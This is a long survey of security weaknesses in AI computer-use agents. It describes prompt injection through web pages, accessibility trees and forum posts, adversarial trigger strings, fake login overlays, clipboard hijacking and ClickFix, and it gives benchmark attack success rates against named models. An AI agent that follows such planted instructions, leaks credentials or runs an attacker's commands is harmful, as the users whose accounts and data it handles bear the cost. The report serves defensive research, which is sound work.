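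Four of the five agents worked from screenshots alone, but this did not protect them from the accessibility leak. Android notifies accessibility services when the text in a box changes, whether a person or an agent entered it, so an agent can leak private data through an interface it never uses. Zhang and colleagues say the notices also contain passwords in plain text, but their trials measured the leak of a payee's name, so the evidence about passwords is less direct.

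In the fake login attack, the malicious app used its accessibility access to detect when the messaging app WeChat opened, then covered it with a copy of the login page. The user had already given the agent the login details, and every agent entered them in every trial. A good copy might also fool a person, but even a cautious agent would have difficulty telling a real dialog from an imitation, because Android has no trusted indicator that these agents could check.

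The leak that needed no permission came from how the agents' developers chose to send text. Open-AutoGLM, MobA and Mobile-Agent-v3 sent some or all of their text as an unprotected broadcast, which any app on the phone can register to receive. AppAgent and AppAgentX avoided this leak by using a direct input command.

The most serious attack moved from the phone to the PC. Four agents inserted text chosen by the model into PC commands without separating the text from the command itself. In a demonstration on AppAgent, a phone app with ordinary permissions planted text on the screen, the model copied it, and the PC ran part of it as a command. The phone's sandbox still confined the app, but the agent acted as a confused deputy by passing the attacker's text to the PC.

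Zhang and colleagues recommend several changes that agents' developers could make now:

- Send screenshots directly to the PC without saving them where another app can change them.
- Restrict messages that contain typed text to the intended receiver.
- Check which app is in front before and after each action, and compare it with a list of apps that the task needs.
- Keep the model's text separate from commands on the PC.
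- Decide when to ask for the user's approval from what an action does, because a model that has read a false screen may treat a dangerous action as routine.

These measures would fix much of what the study found, but not the accessibility leak. The paper's advice on that attack concerns shared memory and temporary files, and would not stop Android from sending notices about typed text. Android 14 does let developers hide sensitive fields from services that do not declare themselves assistive tools. Otherwise, users have to be careful about which apps they allow to use the accessibility interface. In the longer term, Zhang and colleagues want agents to check the phone's state through a system interface that other apps cannot fake. They say no such interface exists yet.

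The trials show that the attacks work, but not how often they happen. All the attacks require a malicious app on the phone. Commercial agents may have defences that the open-source projects lack. Agents that manufacturers build into their phones have different privileges and would need separate tests.

Zhang and colleagues also had difficulty reporting the problems. They contacted companies including Tencent and Alibaba, but the open-source projects did not clearly fall under the companies' programmes for reporting vulnerabilities, and the projects' own pages had no private channel for security reports. The researchers used public contacts and outside reporting services instead. Their paper does not report any fixes.

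### Untrusted text in the tree

A web browser builds an accessibility tree from each page, so the page's author controls much of the tree's content. Pages often include labels for screen readers that sighted visitors never see, so someone watching an agent work may not see the text that misled it. Attackers can also plant text that appears in screenshots, but the tree lets them reach the agent without putting anything in the image.

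*Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025) tested this route on a web agent that ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, in a research framework called Browser Gym. Browser Gym puts the user's goal, the page's accessibility tree and a list of available actions into a single prompt. The model replies with an action, and the framework performs it if the format is valid. Nothing outside the model checks whether the action came from the user's goal or from the page.

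Johnson and colleagues planted triggers in the pages. A trigger is a string of text that a search program has adjusted until it makes the model give a chosen reply, and it need not look like an instruction to a human reader. The researchers first found a trigger for a single user instruction on a single page. They then looked for triggers that would work whatever the user had asked for, because an attacker would rarely know that in advance.

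For each of five real websites, the researchers developed a trigger using 25 instructions and tested it on 200. Their aims included making the agent click on an advertisement, follow a link or close the page. The success rate was at least 83% on every site. Many of the failures involved instructions with one obvious action, such as clicking a logo to return to the homepage.

A harder test used one trigger across different login pages to make the agent send the user's login details to an outsider. Johnson and colleagues developed the trigger on copies of eight pages and tried it on eleven others. The agent leaked the username or password on six of the eleven, including three where it leaked both. The scenario assumed that a malicious browser extension had added the trigger to the page. Such an extension could often read the password as the agent typed it, so the result matters more as evidence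 that one trigger can work on unfamiliar pages than as a new way to steal passwords.

These success rates are weak evidence about current commercial agents. The search used the internal workings of one small model, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the internal workings of their models. The triggers failed on a Llama 2 model and a Mistral model, although earlier research that searched across several models at once had found triggers that worked on them. An attacker also needs control of some part of the page, such as a comment or an advertisement.

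A stranger can also write instructions in ordinary language, so the design problem exists even without triggers. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), such an attack can bias an answer, cause unintended actions, or expose private information.

Johnson and colleagues call for agents to filter the text they receive and for prompts that are harder to override. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking different kinds of input against each other. For instance, a harness could flag text that appears in the accessibility tree but not in the screenshot. This would catch some hidden instructions, but it would also flag many legitimate labels written for blind users and miss visible instructions, such as one in a product review.

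### Apple's new permissions

macOS 27 put the power to control other programs under a permission called Device Control and Data Access. In *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5 device control*, dmccluskey (2026), a member of a forum for Mac administrators, reported the new prompts in August 2026, while the system was still in testing. An Apple engineer confirmed in *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta* that macOS 27 also stopped administrators from granting accessibility access through an older kind of configuration profile.

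In *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, Hackett (2026) quotes a description of the permission in version 27.2. A single switch let an app read and send e-mail, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app. A user who wanted an agent to sort receipts in Mail also had to let it control Messages and the browser.

Apple was also concerned about a separate permission, Full Disk Access. macOS normally keeps programs out of certain folders, such as those that hold mail and messages, even when they run in the user's own account. Full Disk Access removes this restriction. Backup and security software needs it to copy or scan everything, but developers of other software had begun to ask for it too.

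On 2 October 2026, Apple announced that it would tighten Full Disk Access. According to *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls* (Voorhees, 2026), the company cited the dangers of AI agents and said users would be able to grant such access only "with very explicit user action". Apple warned that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that could expose files, e-mails, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding the risk, and it expected more capable and autonomous agents to make this worse (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*).

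The new controls appeared on 16 November in the second beta of macOS 27.3. Apple split Device Control and Data Access into two permissions:

- Accessibility is for assistive technology, such as screen readers and voice control.
- System & App Protection Override is for other programs that control apps, which includes most computer-use agents.

With System & App Protection Override, the user can choose which apps a program may control, such as Mail but not Messages. The user can still give a program control of the whole Mac after confirming a long list of warnings, or require it to request access each time it needs it. macOS shows an indicator in the menu bar while a program is using the permission to control another app.

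Full Disk Access changed in a similar way. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the new steps from a Mac developer's point of view. The default button now lets the user choose particular folders. To grant full access, the user must click a separate red button for each type of data and then enter a password. An agent that does not know the password cannot grant itself full access this way.

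The third macOS 27.3 beta added Private Folders, which lets an app request particular sensitive folders instead of Full Disk Access, according to Pandey (2026) in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*. Levytam (2026) reports in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access* that the prompts also show how many e-mails or messages the app could read. A number in the thousands may convey the risk better than a general warning about data.

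As of 7 December 2026, Apple had not released macOS 27.3 to the public. That day, it gave developers a release candidate, which will become the public version if no more bugs appear, according to MacRumors (*macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Release Candidate Now Available for Developers*, 2026). AppleInsider expected the public release later in December (*iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available*, 2026).

### The argument over Apple's design

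Several Mac writers had feared that Apple would make powerful software too difficult to use, but the beta reassured them. Tsai quotes John Gruber, who called it "a very considered design" and thought it gave users more control over their Macs. Hackett considered it a solid balance. Viticci (2026) titled a review *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*.

There is also a good security argument for the change, because choosing individual apps reduces an agent's ambient authority. This brings it somewhat closer to Hardy's capabilities, in which a program receives only what a job requires. If a malicious web page takes over an agent that can control only the browser and a spreadsheet, the page cannot use the agent to operate Messages.

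The limits are still broad, because permission to control Mail covers reading, sending and deleting. An agent that can control a browser can use every website where the user is logged in. Tsai (2026) points out in a second post, *System & App Protection Override*, that a program without Full Disk Access may still reach some protected data by controlling other apps. For instance, Mail is allowed to open the mail folder, so an agent that controls Mail can read what it displays. A user who withholds access to a folder may not realise that an app the agent is allowed to control can open it.

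The most common complaint is about interruptions. Tsai quotes Peter Steinberger, a developer who works with agents, as saying that people asked Apple for fewer alerts so that agents could work without "constant babysitting" and got frightening new ones instead. Steinberger had a Mac with no personal data on it, but could not use it unattended to build apps. His objection is reasonable, since a separate machine is one of the safer places to run an agent. Apple's warnings are about exposing the user's data, so they are much less relevant on a computer that holds none.

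Prompts also become less useful as they become more frequent. A person who approves the same request twenty times a day will probably stop reading it, so the option to ask every time suits an occasional task better than an agent that works all afternoon. The menu bar indicator has a similar weakness. If a window manager keeps it on all day, the user may not notice when an agent starts to control something unexpected. Pogorelec reports that early testers could not dismiss the indicator and found it annoying when it appeared for tools they already trusted, such as window managers. Tsai links to instructions for hiding it.

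Developers objected that an app in the second beta could not tell macOS which folders it needed. It also could not find out which ones the user had allowed. It had to show instructions for the user to follow in System Settings. Apple advised users who were unsure what to choose to ask the developer. Tsai also quotes Kevin Grant, who doubted that apps would cope with every combination of permissions and thought an app should be able to propose the combination it needed.

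Private Folders partly addresses this objection, but Pandey describes requests for folders, not for control of particular apps. Requests for apps are harder for an agent anyway. A backup program needs the same access every day, but an agent's developer cannot know whether the next task will involve a calendar, a spreadsheet or a tax program. An agent could request access to each app when it needed it, but that would bring back the interruptions.

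Tsai would also like a read-only option. It would let an agent check a folder of invoices without being able to delete any, which would limit the damage from the agent's own mistakes. It would protect less against prompt injection, because an agent that can read a document and use the network can still send the contents to someone else.

The new choices apply only to new requests. Apple says existing permissions will remain in effect, so an agent given control of the whole Mac under version 27.2 will keep it after the update unless the user removes it. This avoids breaking software that people depend on, including assistive tools, but the people who adopted agents earliest and gave them the most access may never see the new warnings. Apple could have asked them to review only the permissions they had given to agents, though it would have needed a reliable way to tell which programs were agents.

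Apple faces a version of that problem with assistive technology. Developers of assistive tools can request an entitlement, a special authorisation from Apple, that keeps the simpler approval process for new installations. Pogorelec reports that known apps keep their existing behaviour for now, even without the entitlement. The entitlement gives Apple more say than Microsoft has over UI Access. It may also produce difficult cases, because a computer-use agent is assistive technology for a person who cannot use a keyboard or mouse and relies on the agent for everything.

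## Screenshots, and the gap between seeing and clicking

Many agents work from screenshots alone. A screenshot doesn't record where each part of the screen came from, and it goes out of date while the model is deciding what to do.

### What the picture leaves out

On a modern desktop, each program draws its windows separately, and the compositor then stacks them and works out which one is visible at each point. Until the windows are combined, the operating system can connect every part of the picture with a program. A screenshot stores only the colour of each pixel, about two million of them on a full-HD display, and doesn't record which program drew it.

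Suppose a genuine system warning appears beside an open browser, and an advertiser has drawn a box on the web page that looks just like it. A person might notice that the fake box moves when the page scrolls. But the model receives one image containing two similar rectangles, each with a heading and two buttons.

The operating system has the information to tell them apart. Windows can report which window lies under a given point and which process owns it. macOS can list the visible windows with their owners, positions and stacking order. X11 desktops keep a similar list, although each program supplies its own process number. Wayland does not give this information to ordinary programs. The usual screenshot functions return none of it, and a typical harness sends the model only the image.

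A harness on Windows or macOS could add a note saying which program owns each part of the screen. The note would show that the advertiser's warning is fake, because only the browser occupies that spot. The harness would have to send the note to the model separately from the image, since a web page could imitate any label drawn in the image. Like the accessibility tree, the note would not show who wrote each part of a web page.

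Window lists are incomplete too. Xu notes in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) that notification banners on GNOME, a common Linux desktop, appear in screenshots but not in the window list, because the compositor draws them itself.

### While the model is thinking

The check-to-use gap is the time between inspecting something and acting on it, during which it can change. In an example familiar to programmers, a program checks that it is allowed to open a file, but someone swaps the file before the program opens it.

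Xu measured the gap for an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 on an Ubuntu desktop. Over ten tasks, the average time between screenshot and action was 6.51 seconds, with a range from 3.18 to 13.23. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, describe how this can go wrong without any attacker. The Forbes home page loads an advertisement after the rest of the page. If the advertisement took one second to appear and the agent took the average time that Xu measured, the sequence would be:

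- **0.0 seconds:** The harness captures the page, which shows a link to an article.
- **1.0 seconds:** The advertisement loads and covers the link.
- **6.5 seconds:** The harness clicks where the link was, and the browser opens the advertisement.

The model chose the right place and the harness clicked there. A person would usually have seen the advertisement arrive and avoided it.

Jiang and colleagues give an exact condition for this kind of failure. Let s₁ be the state of the page when the agent observes it and s₂ its state when the agent acts. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable when:

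s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂)

A change to the page, such as a clock ticking, is harmless as long as the action still has the same effect. A click at fixed coordinates applies to whatever is there at the time, while a click on a named page element can follow that element when the layout moves.

This difference showed up when Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. The seven agents that clicked at coordinates failed every case. The other three acted on page elements and withstood all the layout changes, but they failed whenever a value changed or something expired. In one test, the user wanted a ticket if it cost no more than $600. While the model was deciding, the price rose from $500 to $700 but the "Buy" button stayed in the same place, and every agent bought the ticket.

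A malicious website could deliberately time such changes. Its owner would not need to run a program on the user's computer or write text that misleads the model.

### Looking again before the click

One remedy is to check the screen again just before acting. Jiang and colleagues built a monitor that tracks a web page's structure and layout while the model is choosing an action, and cancels the action if something relevant changes. They tested it on an agent from OpenAI's sample code, ten times in each of 14 cases. The agent, which had failed all 14 cases without the monitor, failed none with it. Warning the model in its instructions that pages might change made no measurable difference.

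The monitor leaves about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click, because browsers cannot perform the two as one step. An attacker could still change the page in that interval, but would have difficulty predicting its timing. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept an action together with a condition, such as the identity and position of its target, and perform the action only if the condition still holds. An operating system could handle clicks similarly.

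Page monitoring cannot detect another program's window appearing over the browser. Xu therefore built a check for the whole desktop. It takes a second screenshot and looks for changes in the area around the click, the rest of the screen and the list of windows. The check adds less than a tenth of a second to each action.

Xu assumed that a hostile program was already running in the user's session. In 45 trials without the check, this program put its own window over a button between the screenshot and the click, and Claude Opus 4.6 clicked on that window every time. A full-screen overlay received 30 of 45 clicks. With the check, the harness stopped the action in all 180 trials that used overlays or swapped windows.

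That result is less impressive than it sounds because half of the 180 trials used a small banner or a dialog, neither of which had ever redirected a click even without the check. Xu also counted a click as redirected if it landed in the hostile program's window. Such a click missed the agent's target, but clicking a fake button does not by itself move money.

The desktop check was almost useless against changes with no visible effect. In another 45 trials, a web page changed invisibly so that an order form went to the attacker. The check stopped only one of these orders, because an unrelated animation triggered it.

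The check also has to tolerate ordinary screen activity. Xu saw no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker, but calibrated the check on a quiet desktop. It cancels an action when more than 0.2% of the screen away from the click has changed, which on a full-HD display is a patch about 64 pixels square. A video or a new chat message could easily exceed this limit, while a single changed digit in a price probably would not, unless it was close to the button. After each cancelled action, the model has to process the screen again and choose a new action, so an agent on a busy screen might make little progress.

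The two methods cover different changes:

| Change or deception | Second screenshot | Page monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| An advertisement covers a link | Detects it | Detects it |
| Another program's window covers the browser | Detects it | Misses it |
| A price changes in small text | May miss it | Detects it |
| A form's destination changes invisibly | Misses it | May detect it |
| A fake button was there from the start | Misses it | Misses it |
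| Text on the page misleads the model | Misses it | Misses it |

### Microsoft's tests of Operator

*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, a study by Microsoft researchers (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025), describes an attack using a fake button that was present from the start. The researchers mainly tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked in its own browser. They asked it to enter a blog and summarise the latest post. Operator clicked the only visible button, which triggered a simulated payment on another site where the user was logged in. That site treated the click as the user's own, and no one could tell otherwise from its logs.

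The hidden payment control was already there when Operator looked at the page, so a second screenshot would have matched the first. Operator failed because it trusted the button's label to describe what the button did, although Jones and colleagues describe this as a check-to-use problem.

In another case, a forum post led Operator through a series of ordinary-looking actions that ended with the attacker's code running inside the agent's container. Operator had treated a stranger's post as reliable advice, and its environment had let it create files in a sensitive location. The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI, which strengthened the sandbox, blocked access to sensitive locations and restricted which files the agent could create. OpenAI also added mitigations for the payment case.

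The study assumes a remote attacker who can control web pages, linked files, interface elements or the output of tools, but cannot alter the model or the agent's platform. The agent works in a session where the user is logged in, and nothing asks the user to log in again between tasks. Jones and colleagues sort the resulting risks into seven classes:

- **Deceptive interfaces:** A control does something other than what the agent sees.
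- **Code execution:** Steps that look harmless separately combine to run an attacker's code.
- **Exposed reasoning:** The model's intermediate reasoning leaks, revealing its plans or private information.
- **Bypassed approval:** The agent takes a risky action without asking the user.
- **Indirect prompt injection:** The agent follows instructions planted in content it reads.
- **Unclear identity and excessive delegation:** Other systems mistake the agent's actions for the user's, or the agent does more than the user intended.
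- **Harmful content:** The agent repeats false information or discloses personal details.

The paper blames three design flaws in these agents. They do not track where input came from, they only weakly connect what an interface shows with what an action does, and they have too little control over memory and delegated authority. A later discussion of root causes puts less weight on memory and adds that agents use the same tools, such as text editors, for private planning and for actions that affect the outside world.

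Jones and colleagues say they found similar weaknesses in several other agents that they do not name. They give no success rates, so the study shows what can go wrong but not how often.

### How often planted text works

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones et al., 2025) connects an Ubuntu virtual machine to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing service. Its 864 tests combine nine ordinary tasks with 24 harmful goals and four variations in wording. The attacker can write only where an ordinary user could, such as in a forum comment.

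A script checked whether the harm had happened, for example whether a file had disappeared. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs, and the main tests started with the agent already on the page containing the planted text. Both choices raise the measured rate. Attacks succeeded in 42.9% of tests against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% against Operator. Operator did well largely because it asked for confirmation. When the researchers simulated an inattentive user who approved everything, the attack success rate against Operator rose to 30.9%.

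*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases, with visible instructions planted in pop-ups, messages and e-mails on copies of five services, including Amazon and BBC News. Three language models judged by majority vote whether the agent had completed the harmful task, and their verdict matched human labels 95% of the time. On the services where agents did worst, attacks succeeded 51% of the time against computer-use agents and 100% of the time against browser agents.

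The user's own request strongly affected how often the agent attempted the planted task. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted it in 97% of cases when the user asked it to reply to e-mails, but in only 17% when the user asked for a summary. An instruction to send something is more plausible when the agent is already writing replies.

OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark by Kuntz and colleagues, has a wider scope. According to *OSGuard* (2026), it tests prompt injection, deliberate misuse by the user, and the model's own misbehaviour. A language model judges the outcomes, and Liao and colleagues object that planted text could mislead the judge too.

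The attacks in RedTeamCUA (Liao et al., 2025) and VPI-Bench (Cao et al., 2025) used fixed text, which newer models often resist. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested hand-written attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in a browser. None of 140 multi-step attacks succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. Saban argues that the high rates in earlier papers came largely from attack text optimised by a program and from models that are now retired. RedTeamCUA and VPI-Bench did not use optimised text, so the older models more likely explain their results.

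Liao and colleagues also tested later models and found rates of 83% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% for Claude Opus 4.6, much higher than Saban found. They used 50 tasks chosen because earlier attacks on them had worked especially well, so these figures are closer to a worst case than an average. The tasks also included jobs such as installing software from online instructions, where an agent has to follow a stranger's text to do what the user wants.

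Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can adapt. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks and counted an attack as successful when a verifier confirmed that it had met its goal. The original text succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. With up to 64 attempts per task, revised text succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% against the other five agents.

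Many of those attacks only had to change the agent's answer. When the goal was to change something in an application, the rate fell to 7.9% for Sonnet 5 and 28.5% for GPT-5.5. These figures are more relevant to payments or deleted files, though a false answer can also do harm if the user relies on it.

The same pattern appears in computer-use agents. In *SIR* (2026), an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash blocked a fixed attack completely, but an attacker that learned from the agent's refusals succeeded on 28% of tasks.

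The results of AI companies' own tests also depend heavily on the method. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan that tests whether planted instructions can make a model take harmful actions. Gray Swan collected the attacks in public competitions and did not adapt them to Fable 5.1. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 4.1% chance of success when the model operated a graphical interface and a 0.3% chance when it wrote code. These figures are for the model without Anthropic's specific protections against prompt injection.

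Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give false confidence. In a separate coding test, an adaptive attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded at least once in 31 of them. With Anthropic's injection detectors turned on, the attacker succeeded in 18. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know exactly how the target is set up, and that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. But an attacker may be able to practice on their own copy of a commercial agent before attacking someone else's.

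Repeated attempts also made attacks on graphical interfaces more likely to succeed. According to Anthropic's figures from February 2026, reported by VentureBeat, an attacker could mislead Claude Opus 4.6 with one attempt 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, this rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Later that year, Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. Browser results do not show how well a model would resist attacks when using a whole desktop, where it also reads other programs' windows and can change local files.

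### Limits on what an agent can capture

Limiting what a screenshot captures can keep misleading text from reaching the model and private messages from leaking through the image. Operating systems offer several ways to limit screen capture, but each one removes something an agent might need.

X11 normally sets no limits on screen capture. Windows has the system dialog and yellow border described earlier, but older functions let an ordinary desktop program copy the screen without asking. macOS has required the user's permission for screen recording since 2019. On Wayland, a program normally asks through a portal, and the user chooses a window or a whole screen.

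Permission to record the whole screen covers anything that appears there while recording continues. Someone who grants it so that an agent can work on a spreadsheet may also expose a message from their doctor that arrives an hour later. Sharing only the spreadsheet window would keep that message private. But if the spreadsheet program opened an error message in a separate window, the agent might miss it and keep clicking a button that no longer responds.

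Applications can also hide their windows from screenshots. On Windows, a program can make its window appear as a blank area or not at all. In 2025, the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots by default on Windows 11 to keep messages out of Recall, a Microsoft feature that regularly saves pictures of the screen. Android apps can block screenshots too, and banking apps often do. Microsoft warns in its documentation that the Windows setting does not guarantee protection, since someone can still photograph the display.

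For an agent, a blank area in a screenshot is safer than a missing window, because the agent can tell that something is there and ask the user for help. A window missing from the screenshot is still on the real screen and still receives clicks, so an agent might aim for a button in the mail program and click the password manager in front of it. Another screenshot would not help, because the password manager would be missing from that one too. The harness would have to query the operating system to find out which window was under the pointer.

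These settings do not distinguish between spyware and an agent the user chose. A bank that hides its app from malicious recorders also hides it from an agent that a customer wants to use to pay a bill. Signal lets users turn the protection off, but if the bank's app has no such setting, the customer has to make the payment personally.

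## The clipboard

The clipboard holds whatever a person or program last copied, so that another program can paste it. Its contents do not normally appear on the screen, so an agent that works from screenshots cannot check the data it copies and pastes.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. The agent opens the invoice, copies the payment reference, switches to the bank's website and pastes the reference into a form. Between the copy and the paste, the reference is on the clipboard, where most programs on the desktop can read or replace it.

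### Who can read and write

| System | Who can replace the contents | Who can read them | What the reader learns about the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Most programs in the session | Most programs in the session | Which window last wrote to the clipboard, and sometimes a web address |
| macOS | Any running program | Any running program | Nothing, unless the copying program adds a label |
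| X11 | Any program connected to the display | Any program connected to the display | Which window holds the copied data |
| Wayland | Normally a program the user has just clicked or typed in | Normally the program with keyboard focus | Only the data formats on offer |

On macOS, a counter goes up each time someone copies something, and programs can watch it to detect new content to read. A blog post from Clipgate, a clipboard tool, notes that there is no permission check or log, and calls the clipboard "closer to a global variable than to a guarded resource". In *Sandbox Permissions for Clipboard Monitoring and Modification in a macOS App*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer confirms that a program can record everything the user copies.

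The Windows clipboard can carry a little more information about where text came from. As Lawrence (2024) explains in *Attack Techniques*, browsers built on Chromium, such as Chrome and Edge, attach the page's address to text copied from the web. Firefox does something similar. A program could check this address before accepting a paste and warn the user if the text came from an untrusted site. Windows has put a comparable label on downloaded files since 2003. But the clipboard label helps only if the receiving program checks it, and a hostile program can omit the label or write a false one.

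X11 has no central clipboard store, so the program the user copied from keeps the text and sends it to any program that requests it. Wayland is stricter, because the compositor normally offers the clipboard only to the program the user is working in. Clicking on a window therefore gives its program access to the clipboard, and when an agent does the clicking, the agent decides which programs can read the contents. Some compositors also support a separate protocol for clipboard managers, which lets a program read and replace the contents in the background.

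### History and synchronisation

Many systems now keep more than the last item copied. Windows can store the last 25 items and copy them to the user's other computers, if the user turns these features on. The history built into macOS keeps items for 30 minutes to seven days, according to Paste, which sells a competing product. Separate clipboard managers can keep much more. MacRumors' *Pastebot 3 for Mac Adds Rule-Based Organization, Powerful Paste Filters* (2026) describes one that stores up to 1,500 items, synchronises them between Macs and can automatically save text copied on an iPhone.

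A password that an agent needs on the clipboard for a few seconds may stay in the clipboard history for a week and appear on other devices. Pastebot lets users exclude particular apps, such as a password manager, but that exclusion does not help if the agent copies a password from an ordinary text file.

Synchronisation also works in the other direction. Apple's Universal Clipboard lets a user copy something on an iPhone and paste it on a nearby Mac. Even with no attacker involved, if the user copies a restaurant's address on the phone while the agent is paying the invoice on the Mac, the agent may paste the address into the payment form.

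### The wrong reference, or a secret left behind

An attacker can replace text that an agent has copied. Criminals already use malware that detects when someone copies a cryptocurrency address and replaces it with one of the criminals' own. A person may not notice, because the addresses are long and look random. If an agent copies in one turn and pastes in the next, such malware has plenty of time to make the switch, because the model takes several seconds to choose each action.

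A harness can shorten this gap by running the copy and paste as one batch. It can also read the clipboard just before pasting and compare it with the text the agent selected. After the paste, the model can check the form in a new screenshot before submitting it, although a narrow text box may hide part of the reference.

Typing the reference would avoid the clipboard, but a model that reads it from a screenshot may mistake a zero for the letter O. The accessibility tree is often a better source because it gives the harness the exact text without using the clipboard.

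The agent may also use the clipboard when the model has only output a typing action. Some harnesses enter long text by writing it to the clipboard and generating the "Paste" keystroke. The developer of a Mac clipboard manager describes the same method in the forum post *Clipboard manager rejected under Guideline 2.4.5 for using CGEvent.post*. This overwrites whatever the user had copied and leaves the agent's text on the clipboard.

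A payment reference left on the clipboard does little harm, but any program that can read the clipboard can read a password left there. Password managers often clear the clipboard after a short time and mark passwords so that clipboard history tools skip them. A harness could do the same, but a program monitoring the clipboard could still read a secret before the harness clears it, so it is safer never to put secrets there.

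### Scams that persuade people to paste commands

In a ClickFix scam, a web page shows a fake error message or a fake check that the visitor is human. When the visitor clicks it, the page silently puts a command on the clipboard. It then shows instructions for pasting the command somewhere that will run it. The command typically installs software that steals information.

Microsoft (2025) first observed ClickFix in e-mail campaigns between March and June 2024, and within about a year saw it target thousands of devices every day. It has since grown much more common. According to Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), ClickFix accounted for 12.8% of the intrusions the company observed through its Defender security software between June 2025 and June 2026.

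ClickFix works without exploiting a flaw in the browser or the operating system. Browsers let a page write to the clipboard after a click because ordinary "Copy" buttons depend on it, and the operating system runs the pasted command because the user entered it. There is no trust boundary between the web page and the command line, so text passes from one to the other without any check on its source.

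Lawrence describes similar scams from around 2011, in which attackers gained access to people's Facebook accounts by persuading them to paste code into the browser's address bar. Browser makers responded by stripping the prefix that made the pasted text run as code. Chromium and Firefox now also block pasting into their developer tools by default.

Scammers have adapted to such measures by changing where they ask people to paste. Early ClickFix pages often sent people to Windows Terminal, a program for typing commands. Microsoft suggests that scammers switched to the Run dialog, a small box for starting programs, because Terminal's warning about pasting several lines at once may have put victims off. SecurityWeek's *ClickFix Attack Uses Windows Terminal to Evade Detection* describes a later campaign that went back to Terminal.

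An agent could also fall for ClickFix, because the fake test looks like something it must pass to finish its task. Jones and colleagues tested Operator and found that an agent can follow a stranger's technical advice until it runs the attacker's code. A ClickFix page aimed at an agent is a form of prompt injection, so the attack's success also depends on how well the model resists prompt injection.

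### The clipboard problem in ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Within days, a hacker known as Pliny demonstrated a clipboard attack on it. Pliny had changed a website so that every button put a phishing link on the clipboard. If the agent clicked a button there while doing a task, the link would still be on the clipboard when the user next pasted something.

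Android Authority quotes Pliny as explaining that the agent had clearly learned to recognise prompt injections but never saw this text. The page's own code copied it to the clipboard, so training the model to be more suspicious of what it reads would not have solved the problem. The browser treated the agent's click as a request to copy, and the user would have assumed the clipboard held what they had last copied themselves.

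OpenAI responded in general terms, referring Fortune (2025) to comments by Dane Stuckey, its head of security. Stuckey described systems for detecting and blocking attacks quickly, a "logged out mode" in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode" that helps users follow what the agent does on sensitive sites. Neither mode addresses this attack very well, because the harm comes later, when the user pastes the link, and someone watching the agent would see only an ordinary click.

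OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described automated testing to find weaknesses in the agent before criminals do. Fortune reported OpenAI's view that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The clipboard attack looks easier to fix than prompt injection in general, because a browser could refuse to let pages write to the user's clipboard while an agent is clicking.

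The security firm NeuralTrust found a related weakness in Atlas's address bar, which accepts both web addresses and requests to the agent. If a user pasted text that resembled a web address but was not a valid one, Atlas could treat it as a request from the user and apply fewer safety checks. Daily Security Review's *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Vulnerability* explains that a fake "Copy link" button could put such text on the clipboard, so a user who pasted the apparent link would give the agent a stranger's instructions. According to Futurism's *Barred Out*, NeuralTrust recommended that Atlas refuse ambiguous addresses and never automatically treat them as requests.

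### Defences that rely on someone noticing

Apple plans to make macOS alert the user when a program reads the clipboard without the user choosing to paste, much as iOS already does. It told developers about the change in April 2025. The alert was off by default in macOS 26 and was still a developer preview in March 2026, according to posts that Tsai (2025) collects in *Pasteboard Privacy Preview in macOS 15.4*. Apple's *AppKit updates*, which covers changes up to June 2026, still lists it as an upcoming feature.

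The delay may be partly because macOS has to check whether the user chose to paste. Tsai quotes the developer Gui Rambo, who found that the preview moves an app's menus into a separate system process. This presumably lets macOS confirm a click on "Paste", much like the system-drawn buttons in user-driven access control. The move also breaks some menu icons.

An agent complicates this because its harness generates the click or keystroke, and Apple's notice does not specify whether generated input counts as the user's. Even if it counts, the alert would still help catch other programs that read a copied password in the background, provided that a person answers it. The alert would not stop a program from replacing the payment reference, because it covers only reading from the clipboard.

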